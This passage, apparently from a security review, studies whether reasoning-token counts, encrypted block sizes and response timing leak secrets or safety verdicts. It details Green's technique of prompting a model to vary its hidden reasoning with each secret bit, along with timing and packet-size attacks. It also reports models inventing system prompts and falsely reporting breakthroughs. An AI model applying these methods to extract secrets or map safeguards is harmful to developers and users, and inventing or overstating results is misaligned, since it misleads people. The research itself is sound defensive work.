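This calculation assumes that all the variation is sampling noise, so that every request in a group would have the same average length if the attacker repeated it forever. Real requests also have lasting differences, because some are simply harder or longer than others. Repetition measures those differences more accurately but does not remove them. If b is the share of the variance that comes from differences between requests, the formula becomes

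AUC = Φ(d / √(2(b + (1 − b)/n))).

The table keeps d at 0.5 for a single response and changes only the source of the variation.

| Variance due to differences between requests | AUC, 1 response | AUC, 25 responses | AUC, unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

The lower rows may be more realistic when the requests are varied. In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) collected 16 responses to each prompt from two models without hidden reasoning. On the Qwen model, a response differed from the median for its own prompt by 43 tokens on average, while the prompts' medians differed from a single fixed value by 132. On the Llama model, the figures were 37 and 95. If both kinds of spread have roughly the same shape, differences between prompts account for close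 to nine-tenths of the variance, and repeating each request without limit would barely improve on using one response. Reasoning models may well have more sampling noise than this, given how much Liu and colleagues changed the length with one word.

Testing more requests doesn't raise the ceiling either; it only gives a more precise estimate of the same AUC. Pairing each sensitive request with a harmless one of the same difficulty does raise the ceiling. Subtracting the harmless request's average length cancels much of the difference between requests, so repetition becomes useful again. Attackers could do this as well as researchers, so a poor result on mixed prompts would not show that the channel is safe.

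### What a graded signal would add

An attacker who can repeat a request 25 times can simply count the refusals. The refusal rate directly estimates the model's leaning, without any assumption about how reasoning length relates to refusal. For a request that the model refuses about half the time, the token count would probably add little information.

Requests that a model refuses about half the time seem to be rare. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) reports that Claude models behaved consistently on 87% to 89% of requests and GPT-5.2 on 75%. For each model, at most one request had a refusal rate between 40% and 60%. On most requests, a model nearly always answers or nearly always refuses, and the visible outcome is least informative there. Twenty-five compliant answers in a row are compatible with a refusal rate of 11%, since a request with that rate would produce such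 a run about one time in twenty. If the model refuses a request 99% of the time, seeing one outcome gives at most 0.08 bits of information.

A graded signal would be most useful in these cases. It could show which of two versions of a refused request came closer to being accepted, which the refusals alone do not reveal. It could also show when the model nearly refused a request that it answered, which might help somebody find weak points in a safeguard.

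However, length is useful to an attacker only if it is a reasonably good signal of refusal. In the example above, where the two groups are equally likely and differ by half a standard deviation, the length of one response gives only about 0.04 bits of information about which group it came from. This information can accumulate over many attempts if the noise is independent. But rewording a request may change the length for reasons unrelated to refusal, and these lasting differences do not average out. An attacker could easily end up tracking the difficulty of the wording instead of the leaning to refuse.

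### An experiment that could settle the question

A convincing experiment would use current commercial models that report reasoning tokens, and would hold fixed everything the customer can control. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) has a usable design, although it studies cost. It fixed the AI model, prompt template, set of 30 mathematics problems, output limit, service and price schedule, then changed one setting at a time, with five calls for each problem. It also included calls that ended without an answer. A study of refusal would need to include them too, because dropping responses that ran out of tokens would remove the longest reasoning from the data.

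The requests should come in matched pairs that ask for the same kind of work, at the same length and difficulty, with only one touching a restricted subject. *Defensive Refusal Bias* shows that vocabulary can change refusal rates even when the meaning stays the same, so its equivalent prompts are a natural starting point. A second set of pairs should differ as much in wording but have no bearing on safety, to measure how much rewording alone changes reasoning length. Most of the requests could be harmless but look alarming. GPT-OSS-20B refused 45% of the harmless prompts in Ri and colleagues' main test, so a researcher can get many near-refusals without asking for anything dangerous.

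Each request would then need two separate batches of responses. The first would estimate the model's leaning from its refusal rate, perhaps with 100 responses or more, and the second would supply the token counts. If the same responses were used for both, chance variation could create a link between refusal rate and token counts. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* reports that Claude and GPT models often refuse part of a request and help with the rest, so a graded score would work better than a simple label. The analysis should exclude blocks by a separate safety classifier, which can be identified by the stop reason on Anthropic's API.

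The main comparison would be among responses that look alike. Among compliant answers, the researcher would test whether the token count predicts how often the model refuses the same request on other occasions, and among refusals, how often it complies. One predictor would use only what the attacker can already read, including the request, the answer and their lengths. A second would add the reasoning-token count. The second predictor's improvement over the first, on requests and topics new to both, would estimate what the count adds, I(S; M | Y).

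The researcher should also allow for the possibility that borderline requests get the longest reasoning, whether the model answers or refuses them. In that case, an AUC for "longer means refusal" could be 0.5 even when length reveals a great deal. Answers with no reasoning tokens should be a separate category, since the decision to skip reasoning could carry information.

About 400 requests in each group would be enough to estimate the AUC to within roughly 0.04 either way, assuming independent groups and a true AUC of 0.64. If the count added nothing in well-matched pairs, even after many repetitions, it would be of little use for predicting refusal in that model and setting. An improvement in prediction that remained after matching and also appeared on new topics would be a real leak, even if a single response revealed little.

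Providers are in the best position to run this experiment. An outsider can estimate the leaning only from repeated outcomes, and this estimate is least precise for the most important requests, those the model almost always answers or almost always refuses. A provider could also read the hidden reasoning and apply detectors like Ri and Yin's to the model's activations, then check whether the billed reasoning token count correlates with the results.

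## Reading a secret through the amount of reasoning

An attacker can write a request that makes the amount of reasoning depend on something the model has been told to conceal. This can give a much stronger signal than the differences in reasoning length that arise on their own. Matthew Green tried this in May 2026 while testing OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs, and described the results in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*.

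### Green's experiment

An application's instructions contain a secret and tell the model never to reveal it. A user asks the model to think about one bit of the secret, and to do a short piece of work if the bit is 0 and a long one if it is 1. The visible answer is the same either way, so the model can follow its instructions literally and still generate far more hidden reasoning for a 1 than for a 0.

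The instruction to keep a secret restricts what the model writes in its answer, but the model can still reason about the secret. Training may not prevent this. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers train models to withhold harmful information from answers but not necessarily to avoid reasoning about it, because training on the reasoning could make it less useful for monitoring.

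Green's test secret was a single byte, 0xA3 in hexadecimal. Its eight bits, from last to first, are 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 and 1. Green ran ten trials for each bit, so 40 of the 80 trials were for a 1 and 40 for a 0. For a 1, the model had to compute a long checksum, a number that programs normally use to detect errors in data. The difference between 1s and 0s appeared in the size of the encrypted reasoning block, the token count and the time before the model responded.

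The visible answer is the same for both values of the bit, so anything the metadata reveals about the bit is a leak. None of the studies of refusal and reasoning length had such a clean comparison.

The experiment was also small, with 80 trials that all used the same byte. Green published charts but no error rate, and did not name the model. Even 80 correct readings out of 80 would be compatible with an error rate of almost 4%. The trials are good evidence that the channel exists, but they don't show how reliable it is or whether it works equally well for longer secrets.

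### Why encryption does not help

As with web traffic, encryption hides the content of the reasoning but not its length. According to Anthropic, a customer who turns off the readable summary still receives the encrypted copy of the reasoning, because the two are separate.

Unless the providers compress the reasoning or add padding of their own, the size of this copy would show the length of the reasoning to within a few tokens. The attacker only needs to tell a short calculation from a long one. From the layout of Anthropic's blocks, Green infers that the company probably uses one of two common ciphers, both of which produce output exactly as long as their input. Green guesses that OpenAI uses a format called Fernet, which rounds the text up to a multiple of 16 bytes, or about four tokens of English. The providers then send the blocks in a text encoding that makes them a third longer, which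 an attacker can easily correct for.

Better key management would not hide the amount of reasoning. Green found that the providers accepted an encrypted block in a different conversation, and even from a different account, and recommended tying each block to its session and account. That would stop this reuse, but each block would be as long as before. A provider could also keep the reasoning on its own servers and send no block, but the customer would still have the token count and the response time.

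### How many requests a secret takes

Suppose that each reading of a bit is wrong 20% of the time and that the errors are independent. The attacker repeats the request nine times and takes the majority. The majority is wrong if at least five of the nine readings are wrong, which has probability

P = Σ C(9, k) × 0.2^k × 0.8^(9 − k), summed over k = 5 to 9,

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k readings out of nine. This comes to 0.0196, or about 2%. A secret of 128 bits, a common length for an encryption key, would take 128 × 9 = 1,152 requests, and two or three of the recovered bits would be wrong on average.

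| Readings per bit | Requests for 128 bits | Chance that a bit is wrong | Average number of wrong bits | Chance that all 128 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 20% | 25.6 | Practically zero |
| 9 | 1,152 | 2.0% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 15 | 1,920 | 0.4% | 0.5 | 58% |
| 21 | 2,688 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 88% |

Majority voting is simple but uses more requests than necessary. With a 20% error rate, one reading carries at most 0.28 bits of information, so any method based on such readings needs at least about 460 requests to recover 128 random bits reliably.

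The 20% error rate is an assumption, and the attacker's actual rate may be lower. With the spread assumed in the earlier example of near-refusals, a 20% error rate corresponds to a separation of 1.7 standard deviations, or long reasoning that is about 2.3 times the length of the short reasoning. Here the attacker chooses the tasks and can make that difference larger. If the long reasoning took ten times as many tokens as the short reasoning, the error rate would fall to about 1%.

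However, models don't always do the work they are asked to. A model might guess the result of a long calculation, or spend hundreds of tokens considering whether the request is allowed. Measurements from a related setting suggest that a 20% error rate is not unrealistically high. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built web pages that led AI agents to browse differently depending on their private task. The attacker got 16.8% of the bits wrong when counting the agent's requests, 22.7% when measuring the amount of data transferred and 26.1% when timing the requests. With an error rate of 26.1%, nine readings per bit would leave about seven wrong bits out of 128.

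Whether two or three wrong bits matter depends on how the attacker can check a guess. There are about 350,000 ways to change up to three bits out of 128, and a computer can try them all quickly if the attacker has, for example, a file encrypted with the key. The nearly correct key is close to useless if every guess has to go through a login page that locks after five failures.

The errors may also be correlated. A model could easily lose its place in a long string and misread the 90th bit the same way every time. Repeating the query would then only make the attacker more confident in the wrong value. An eight-bit secret is too short to test this well.

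Short secrets may be the bigger worry for a developer. Nine requests would reveal, with a 2% chance of error, whether a chatbot's list of forbidden subjects includes a particular company. A limit of 100 requests a day would stretch the recovery of a 128-bit key over 12 days, but it would not slow down an attacker who needs only one such answer. If the attacker is using the developer's app, the developer also pays for the extra reasoning.

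### System prompts that did not exist

After recovering a secret from an application, Green tried to recover the providers' own system prompts, the standing instructions that a company places before every conversation. Green planned to ask true-or-false questions about a prompt's first letter, then its second, and so on. OpenAI's and Anthropic's coding agents refused to help, so Green switched to another tool running Kimi 2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

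The attempt failed because, according to Green, neither the GPT-5 models nor Claude has a system prompt when used through the API. Both still generated replies claiming that they had one, and plausible but made-up text when Green pressed further. Kimi's output described each supposed success as a breakthrough, but all of them were false. ChatGPT's and Claude's web interfaces do have system prompts, but Green did not test them and left the question at "a maybe".

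This failure exposes a weakness of the method. Because the attacker sorts every response into short or long, every question yields a 0 or a 1, whether or not the secret exists. If the model invents a different prompt each time, the readings will probably disagree and the attacker may notice. But if it keeps inventing the same one, the readings will agree and the majority votes will look reliable. Anyone who claims to have recovered a hidden prompt this way therefore needs independent evidence that the prompt is real. The test with 0xA3 doesn't have this problem, since Green had planted the secret and knew its value.

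### What OpenAI and Anthropic replied

Green reported the reuse of encrypted blocks and the side channel to OpenAI and Anthropic through their bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws. By Green's account, OpenAI said it could not reproduce the report, and Green then sent the scripts too late. Anthropic replied that it saw no security implications in either finding but might add a warning for application developers to its documentation. Green called this a fine decision, except that it means trusting developers.

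Anthropic's reply makes some sense if the only secrets at risk belong to developers, who can leave them out of the instructions. But a developer has little control over how long the model reasons, and users of the app can always time the response.

In August 2026, Green added a note to *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* saying that European researchers had turned the post into "a real working attack". That attack, by Panfilov and colleagues, recovered hidden reasoning by reusing encrypted blocks, so it does not confirm the side channel. Searches up to December 2026 found no replication of the experiment with reasoning length.

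Providers took the reuse of blocks more seriously after that work. Panfilov and colleagues report that their attacks no longer succeed, largely because a block now works only in its own conversation and with the model that produced it. Anthropic also tells customers that, for affected accounts, the API returns an error if someone has changed the text before a thinking block. These changes restrict where a customer can use a block but don't affect its length.

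### Checking policy before reasoning

Green suggests that models may have to apply "policy gates" before they reason about a request. A gate would reject a request for secret-dependent work before the model did any of it. Green also raises the main objection, that applying a policy often requires reasoning.

The length of a model's reasoning leaks a secret only if it depends on that secret. Suppose that a separate model checks each request without access to the application's instructions. It may use ten tokens or ten thousand, but that number depends only on chance and on the request, which the attacker wrote, so it can't reveal a secret contained in those instructions.

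A gate inside the main model is riskier because that model has the secret in front of it. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, report an example in which the policy itself caused a leak. They gave three models a secret code to protect. None refused any of 20 harmless requests. When the requests also contained part of the code, one model refused 8 of the 20 and another refused 10, while the third still answered them all. The test used only one secret and one fragment, but chance would rarely produce differences that large. For those two models, a refusal was evidence that the request contained part of the code. The leak was in the visible answer, but reasoning about whether to refuse could vary with the secret in the same way.

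Keeping the gate away from the secret creates a different problem, because many legitimate requests also make the model's work depend on confidential instructions. A shop might tell its assistant to approve refunds below $50 immediately and to go through a longer checklist above that. The amount of reasoning then depends on a confidential threshold whenever a customer asks for a refund. A gate that blocked all such requests would stop the assistant from handling refunds. A more permissive gate would have to recognise hostile requests by their wording, which an attacker can change.

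The gate is therefore most practical for secrets that the model never needs for its task, such as a password. But those secrets don't have to be in the instructions, and the length of the reasoning can't depend on a password that isn't in the text the model reads. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers to leave out anything they would not want a user to see, and to enforce important rules with ordinary software outside the model.

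A more basic reason to follow this advice is that an attacker would often have no need to measure anything. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tried to get 363 models to reveal a secret code placed in their instructions. Of these, 296 wrote it out in full, 50 kept it secret, and 17 were unavailable or unsuitable for the test. A side channel would be most useful against models like the 50 that kept the code, which included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

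If the model does need the information, the alternative is to make its outward behaviour the same whatever the information is. Liang and colleagues tried this with web-browsing agents. Their defence fetches a fixed amount of material regardless of the user's private context, and the agent then makes its choices on a local copy. This lowered the attack's score for recovering users' queries from 0.89 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. An equivalent defence for a reasoning model would make the amount of reasoning look the same for every secret.

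### From an application's secret to a safety verdict

Green's experiment shows that the amount of reasoning can reveal an application's secret. The same method would work on a safety classifier's verdict only if several conditions hold, and they may not.

The model would need access to the classifier's verdict while it reasons. An application's secret is part of the text the model reads, so a request can refer to it, but a classifier's verdict normally goes only to the service. Unless the service passes the verdict on, the model can't follow a request to "think longer if the classifier flagged this". It might invent an answer, as the GPT and Claude models did when Green asked about their system prompts.

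The verdict would also have to stay the same from one reading to the next, as the byte 0xA3 did in all 80 trials. But a verdict applies to one exchange, and adding instructions about how long to reason creates a new one, which the classifier may judge differently. The attacker could end up measuring the effect of the added instructions.

Finally, the attack would only be useful if the attacker didn't already know the verdict. Anthropic tells API customers when a classifier has blocked a request, so they would gain nothing from learning this through token counts. A score showing how close an unblocked request came to the threshold would be more useful, but again the model would need access to the score.

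The model's own tendency to refuse is a less clear case, because it arises within the model that does the reasoning. An attacker could ask a model to estimate how likely it is to refuse a given request and to reason for longer if refusal is likely. The length would then reflect the model's estimate, which could be wrong. If the model would state the estimate openly, the side channel adds nothing. It would matter only for a model that can predict its refusals accurately and has instructions not to discuss them.

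The method applies most directly to safety rules written into a model's instructions, such as a developer's list of subjects a chatbot must avoid or signs of misuse it should watch for. Like the byte in Green's experiment, these rules are in the model's context, stay the same across many requests, and are normally hidden from users. They are longer than a byte, but an attacker would usually need only a paraphrase.

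## Response time as a substitute for the token count

A developer can hide the token count from an app's users, but the users can still time the responses, and response times gave a very similar signal in Green's experiment. Response time is a poorer measure when the generation speed varies or something else adds to the wait. Safety checks can add to the wait, so a delay may also reveal decisions that don't affect the token count.

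### From seconds to tokens

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, break down the time for a response of N tokens as

T = F + g₂ + g₃ + … + g_N,

where F is the time to first token and g_i is the gap before token i. Most of F is time in the queue and time spent processing the prompt. If every gap has about the same length g, the total is close to F + gN, the simpler form that Zheng, Han and colleagues (2024), in *InputSnatch*, use.

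With a reasoning model, the customer cannot see the first R tokens. F is then the time until the first hidden token, and the first visible text arrives after

W = F + gR.

Anyone who can estimate F and g can solve this for R, the reasoning-token count.

The sample record in OpenAI's guide has 1,024 reasoning tokens and 162 others. At 80 tokens per second, each gap lasts 12.5 milliseconds (ms) and the reasoning takes 12.8 seconds. If F is half a second, visible text starts after 13.3 seconds and ends about 2 seconds later. The user can estimate the speed of about 80 tokens per second from the visible text and calculate (13.3 − 0.5) × 80 = 1,024 hidden tokens.

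An error of half a second in F would change this estimate by only 40 tokens, and a 10% error in the speed would change it by about 100. At 320 tokens per second, the reasoning would take 3.2 seconds, and the same half-second error would change the estimate by 160 tokens. The count is therefore somewhat harder to estimate from the response time of a faster service.

The user can measure the speed this way only if the response is streamed. If the whole response arrives at once, the user sees only the total of 15.3 seconds and has to estimate both F and g from other requests. Some apps also hide the model's speed. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes a chat interface that displays one character every 20 ms, however fast the model writes. Its users can still time the wait before the first text.

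### What output length revealed in 2024

*MasterKey* (2023) reported a strong linear relationship between response length and generation time for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat. In *Time Will Tell*, Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024) showed what an eavesdropper could learn from this relationship using only the sizes of the encrypted request and response and the time between them.

In Zhang and colleagues' first task, an eavesdropper tried to identify which language a user was translating English text into. Models split some languages into more tokens than others, so the same number of bytes can take longer to generate in those languages. Zhang and colleagues built a profile of each language from 1,000 translations, then observed 50 requests from the same user. With the user's computer in Ohio and the model in Oregon, the average precision was 83.2%, 75.8% and 81.3% on three translation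 models, with 9 to 12 possible languages. Using exact token counts instead of response times gave results within 1.5 percentage points of these on average.

The eavesdropper also had evidence other than time. On one of the models, the relative sizes of request and response alone gave a precision of about 70%, and adding the token count raised it to 82.5%. The eavesdropper also needed many requests, since a single one gave only 48%.

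In the second task, classification, a model assigned a text to one of two classes and then explained its choice. The explanations for one class tended to be longer. For the open-weight model Gemma2-9B, the class could be inferred from the token count with an average precision of 63% to 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Precision rose by about 15 points when the examples in the prompt also had longer explanations for that class. With such prompts, precision on GPT-4o was 86.9% using exact token counts and 74.7% using response times measured over the internet.

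Zhang and colleagues also measured the correlation between response time and length. It was at least 0.987 for models on their own machine but only 0.370 for GPT-4o, where length explained about 14% of the variation in time. If the timing noise is independent of length, it multiplies the separation d between two groups by this correlation. In the earlier example of near-refusals, d was 0.5 and the token count gave an AUC of 0.64. Timing would give an AUC of 0.64 at a correlation of 0.987 and 0.55 at 0.370.

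The lower figure may be too pessimistic for reasoning models, because the explanations in the classification task were only a few sentences long. At 80 tokens per second, generating 20 extra tokens takes a quarter of a second, and a busy server can easily hide that. Hidden reasoning can vary in length by thousands of tokens, so the differences in response time can be much larger.

### When the text changes the speed

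*Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (Carlini and Nasr, 2024) examines a different problem with converting seconds into tokens, which is that newer serving methods generate predictable text faster. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token it rejects, which it replaces with its own. When it accepts the whole draft, several tokens are ready in little more time than one would take.

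Carlini and Nasr timed the first 100 tokens of GPT-4's answers to easy requests, such as counting to 100, and harder ones, such as writing a program. The June 2023 version was equally fast on both. A preview of GPT-4 Turbo was 10% faster on the easy requests, and the April 2024 release was twice as fast on them. At that ratio, a model could generate 1,024 tokens of difficult reasoning or 2,048 of easy reasoning in 12.8 seconds. The speed of the visible answer may also be a poor estimate of the speed of the reasoning before it.

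These variations in speed also carry information. An eavesdropper could tell with 94.7% accuracy whether a user had asked GPT-3.5 for 50 numbers in order or 50 random ones. The same method achieved only 60% on Claude 3 Opus, because Anthropic's servers sometimes sent several tokens in one packet. When Carlini and Nasr used packet sizes to work out how many tokens each packet contained, accuracy rose to 100%.

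In one laboratory test, Carlini and Nasr used timing to recover a secret number from the prompt. They searched for a question about the first digit that the small model always answered "no" and the large model nearly always answered correctly. When the guessed digit was right, the models disagreed and the second token came late. This worked about 97% of the time. The timing is useful only to an attacker who can choose the question but not read the answer, because the answer itself would reveal whether the guess was right.

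Carlini and Nasr told OpenAI about their attack in January 2024 and Anthropic in April 2024. By then, providers had fixed a related leak, in which packet sizes revealed the length of each token, and Cloudflare published an account of its response. The fix hid packet sizes but not timing, and Carlini and Nasr report that their attack still worked afterwards. A month after they first recorded GPT-3.5's timing patterns, their accuracy on that model suddenly fell to chance, which suggests that OpenAI had changed how it served the model, though possibly for reasons unrelated to security.

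Reasoning models have since limited this method in another way, because an observer can time each gap in a streamed answer but only the total duration of the hidden reasoning.

### Sources of noise

The wait before the first text can vary by far more than half a second. Simple Chat measured this wait for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with different devices and numbers of simultaneous chats. With streaming, the median wait ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds across the combinations tested, and the 95th percentile ranged from 0.67 to 20.30 seconds. In the worst combination, one response in twenty took more than 20 seconds to start, which is as long as a model would need to generate 1,600 hidden tokens at 80 tokens per second. The delay depended mainly on the model and the provider.

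Queueing and network delays add to F. Caching reduces F, often by up to 73% according to Yan and Zhang. An attacker who repeats a request to average out the noise may therefore get one slow response followed by faster ones. API customers can often correct for this, since a cache hit also affects the usage record and the bill. *Isonomy* (2026), a design for hiding cache hits, has to disguise their effect on the response time, the usage record and the bill.

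A service usually batches many customers' requests together, so the time per token for one customer depends partly on everyone else's traffic. Zhang and colleagues avoided this on their own machines by running one request at a time. On GPT-4o, the time per token varied by more than a factor of two even without extreme outliers, while network delay varied by about 30%, so most of the variation seemed to come from OpenAI's servers.

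An attacker can correct for some of the effect of changing traffic on response times. Zhang and colleagues sent a test request every minute, recorded its time to first token and time per token, and took the median of each over five minutes. This correction raised precision by 6 points on the day it helped most and made little difference on days with stable traffic.

Slower changes in response time are harder to remove by repeating requests. If someone sends all the sensitive requests in the morning and all the harmless ones in the evening, the difference in response times may reflect server load. Alternating the two kinds would help, but a timing profile can still become outdated when a provider changes its hardware or software. In Carlini and Nasr's month of tests, their method remained accurate on Claude but gradually became less accurate on GPT-4.

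### Delays caused by safety checks

A safety check can affect timing without revealing its verdict. If a classifier delays every response by 50 ms, the delay shows at most that the classifier exists. The delay can reveal the verdict only if it differs between requests the system classifies as safe and those it classifies as suspicious.

| Screening step | Timing pattern | When it could reveal a verdict |
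|---|---|---|
| Check before generation | The first text arrives later | When suspicious requests get a longer check, or a block returns before the model starts |
| Pause after each chunk of text | Regular pauses or bursts | When suspicious passages take longer to check |
| Check while the model writes the next chunk | Little delay if the classifier keeps up | When a suspicious passage makes the classifier fall behind |
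| Extra check on suspected users | A late start, possibly on every request | When only suspected users get the check |
| Fallback after an early block | The wait includes both models' attempts | Whenever the block triggers a second attempt |
| Fallback partway through a stream | A pause, and perhaps a different pace afterwards | Whenever the pause or change of pace is noticeable |

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated three ways of screening a 160-token answer, split into 16 chunks, with a classifier that takes 36 ms per check. One check at the end added 36 ms, and pausing to check after every chunk added 576 ms. Checking each chunk while the model wrote the next added 36 ms at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. At 320 tokens per second, the classifier fell behind and the added delay rose to 102.5 ms. If the classifier always takes the same time, none of these delays depends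 on its verdict.

Commercial services use several of these arrangements. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, its guardrails by default hold back parts of a streamed response until a scan finishes. Developers have complained that OpenAI models on Azure stream "in big chunks", and AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* relays a fix from users, running the content filter asynchronously, alongside the stream. *Exstill* (2026) describes OpenAI as sometimes running its slower, reasoning-based safety check asynchronously too. This avoids the delay, but users may see some text before the check finishes.

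Two-stage screening is more likely to cause a delay that depends on the verdict, because only suspicious exchanges get the second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on Anthropic's two-stage system, reports that adding a probe to a small classifier cut computation a hundredfold compared with using that classifier alone. The second check would affect response time only if the service held back text until the check finished.

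The difference in response time may be small. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested a staged system on toxic text. A setting that sent most inputs to the slowest stage raised the average delay by about 16 ms, from 58.6 to 74.5 ms. If a borderline request took 16 ms longer than a clearly safe one, and response times otherwise had a standard deviation of 500 ms, an attacker would need about 15,500 requests of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With the same variation, a three-second delay would be noticeable in a single response.

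OpenAI's additional checks could take long enough to notice. In June 2026, OpenAI said that repeated risky biology or cybersecurity requests could temporarily trigger these checks on every request from an account, whatever the subject. Because this status would persist across requests, somebody could detect it by timing harmless ones. In a shorter explanation from July, OpenAI didn't mention checks on every request, so this may have changed.

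The pace of streamed text can also help distinguish a safety check from long reasoning. If the model keeps generating during the check, the service accumulates text and may release it in a burst. Yan and Zhang describe the same effect when a service delays only the first token. After long reasoning, the visible text should arrive at its normal pace.

An API customer can also use the reported token count to interpret a delay. If a response contains 200 reasoning tokens and takes 10 seconds to start, generating those tokens at 80 per second accounts for only 2.5 seconds. The other 7.5 seconds could come from queueing, prompt processing or a safety check. If the provider removed the count, the customer could still estimate it roughly from the delay, but would find it harder to tell what caused the delay.

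A response could take longer because a classifier blocked the request and a fallback model answered instead. According to Anthropic's documentation, when a classifier blocks a streamed request before any output, the wait for the first data includes the declined attempt. Without streaming, a block partway through an answer also adds the time spent generating the text that the API discards. If the first model had written 400 tokens at 80 per second, this would add 5 seconds. API customers can see the fallback in the response, but an app user might have only the delay as evidence. The extra delay would disappear on later turns, which usually go straight to the fallback model.

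Searches up to December 2026 found no study that measured these delays on a current commercial language model and separated them from queueing and reasoning. *Behind the Refusal* (Hackett and Garraghan, 2026) addresses the related problem of detecting from outside when a guardrail has acted. Their company, Mindgard, lists timing, technical response data and wording as the three kinds of signal. It notes that the response to a blocked request may arrive sooner because the model never starts writing. The closest measurement on a real service is in *Exposing the Guardrails*, which used differences in response time to identify several stages of safety filtering in OpenAI's image generators DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3.

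## What eavesdroppers, co-tenants and log readers can infer

Eavesdroppers, other tenants on the same server and people who read logs never see the answer. If they could infer from metadata that it was a refusal, that would suggest the user had asked for something forbidden. Such a leak threatens the user's privacy more than the provider's safeguards, because an observer who doesn't know the request can't use its outcome to improve an attack.

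### Reconstructing text from packet sizes

In *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues discovered the token-length leak that Cloudflare and other companies later fixed. Many services sent each token as soon as the model generated it, so the size of the encrypted packet, minus a fixed overhead, gave the number of characters in the token. The sentence "I need more details about your rash." became the sequence 1, 5, 5, 8, 6, 5, 5, 1.

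Many sentences can fit the same sequence of token lengths. To find the most likely one, Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to translate these sequences into English. They trained it on a large collection of GPT-4's answers so it would learn GPT-4's usual phrasing. A second model guessed each later sentence, using the previous guess as context.

On 10,000 test responses, the attack identified the topic of 53% of opening sentences and reconstructed 27% of them almost exactly. Its success rate on topic fell to 38% over whole responses, partly because assistants use more stock phrases at the start of an answer. It identified the topic of 28% of opening sentences when that topic was missing from the training data. On captured traffic, the attack succeeded on 38% of opening sentences from ChatGPT's website and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot. When the services grouped some tokens together,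 these rates fell to 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Copilot.

Reconstructions count as successful if they get the topic right, which is a lenient standard. One such reconstruction turned a sentence about alcohol and liver function into one about alcohol and sleep patterns. An eavesdropper would have learned that the user was asking about alcohol but would have got the medical concern wrong.

Sending several tokens in each packet makes the attack harder but does not stop it. *NetEcho* (2025), which describes a later attack of the same kind, explains that the eavesdropper can then recover only the total length of the tokens in each packet.

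### Searching for a rare topic

McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could tell that a conversation was about a chosen topic, the legality of money laundering, without reconstructing any text. They sent 28 models 100 phrasings of a question on that topic, 100 times each, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained classifiers on the sizes of the encrypted packets and the time gaps between them, then tested the classifiers on phrasings that were not in the training data.

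They report precision (the share of alarms that are correct) at different levels of recall (the share of target conversations that set off an alarm). To make the test more realistic, they projected precision for traffic with 10,000 ordinary conversations for every one about money laundering. At a recall of 20%, projected precision was 100% for 17 of the 28 models. At a recall of 50%, it was still 100% for eight of those 17 but fell to 10.5% or less for the other nine.

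Such a steep drop suggests that the result depends on very few false alarms. If r is the recall and f is the share of ordinary conversations that set off a false alarm, then

precision = r / (r + 10,000f).

At 50% recall, a precision of 10.5% corresponds to one false alarm in about 2,340 ordinary conversations. A fifth of the 11,716 Quora questions is 2,343, so there was probably a single false alarm in the test data. A precision of 100% would then mean no false alarms in a sample of that size. That result is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 780, and at that rate, precision at 20% recall would be 1.5%.

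McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating and recommend a conservative reading. The attack could work better than their results suggest. It kept improving with more training data on the one model where they tested this, and a real eavesdropper could watch the same user over many conversations. But OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI have since added protections, so the results describe older versions of those companies' services.

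The choice of topic may also have helped the classifiers. The 100 phrasings ask nearly the same question, so the models presumably gave similar answers. The classifiers may have learned to recognise one standard answer, which is easier than recognising a subject that people discuss in many ways.

### Whether encrypted traffic reveals refusals

Neither Weiss and colleagues nor McDonald and Bar Or tested whether an eavesdropper could detect refusals. Refusals might be fairly easy to detect, because they are often short and tend to open with a stock phrase. A classifier block that returns no text should stand out even more, although an error or a dropped connection could look similar. In McDonald and Bar Or's study, providers' content filters made a few of the Quora questions fail, but those questions are not in the data.

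Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, come closer to testing for a safety signal. They recorded 60,000 interactions by sending each of 60 prompts 100 times to each of ten open-weight models. The prompts fell into six categories, including code generation, summarisation and "adversarial requests". Using only the response packets, their classifiers identified the category of new prompts 67.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. For the category that appears to be adversarial requests, recall was 71% and precision 66%.

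That precision depends on one request in six being adversarial. The figures imply that about 7% of the other requests set off a false alarm. If only one request in 1,000 were adversarial, about one alarm in 100 would be correct. The category also describes the request, not the model's response. Pouryousef and colleagues don't separate adversarial requests that the model answered from those it refused.

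An eavesdropper might be better able to infer a safety verdict by recognising which model answered. Pouryousef and colleagues identified the model behind a response with a balanced accuracy of 97.7%, and could usually distinguish even two models built on the same base model. If a service answers blocked requests with a fallback model, an eavesdropper who recognises that model could infer the block. On Anthropic's API, the rest of the conversation usually stays with the fallback model for about an hour, which would give the eavesdropper several chances to recognise it.

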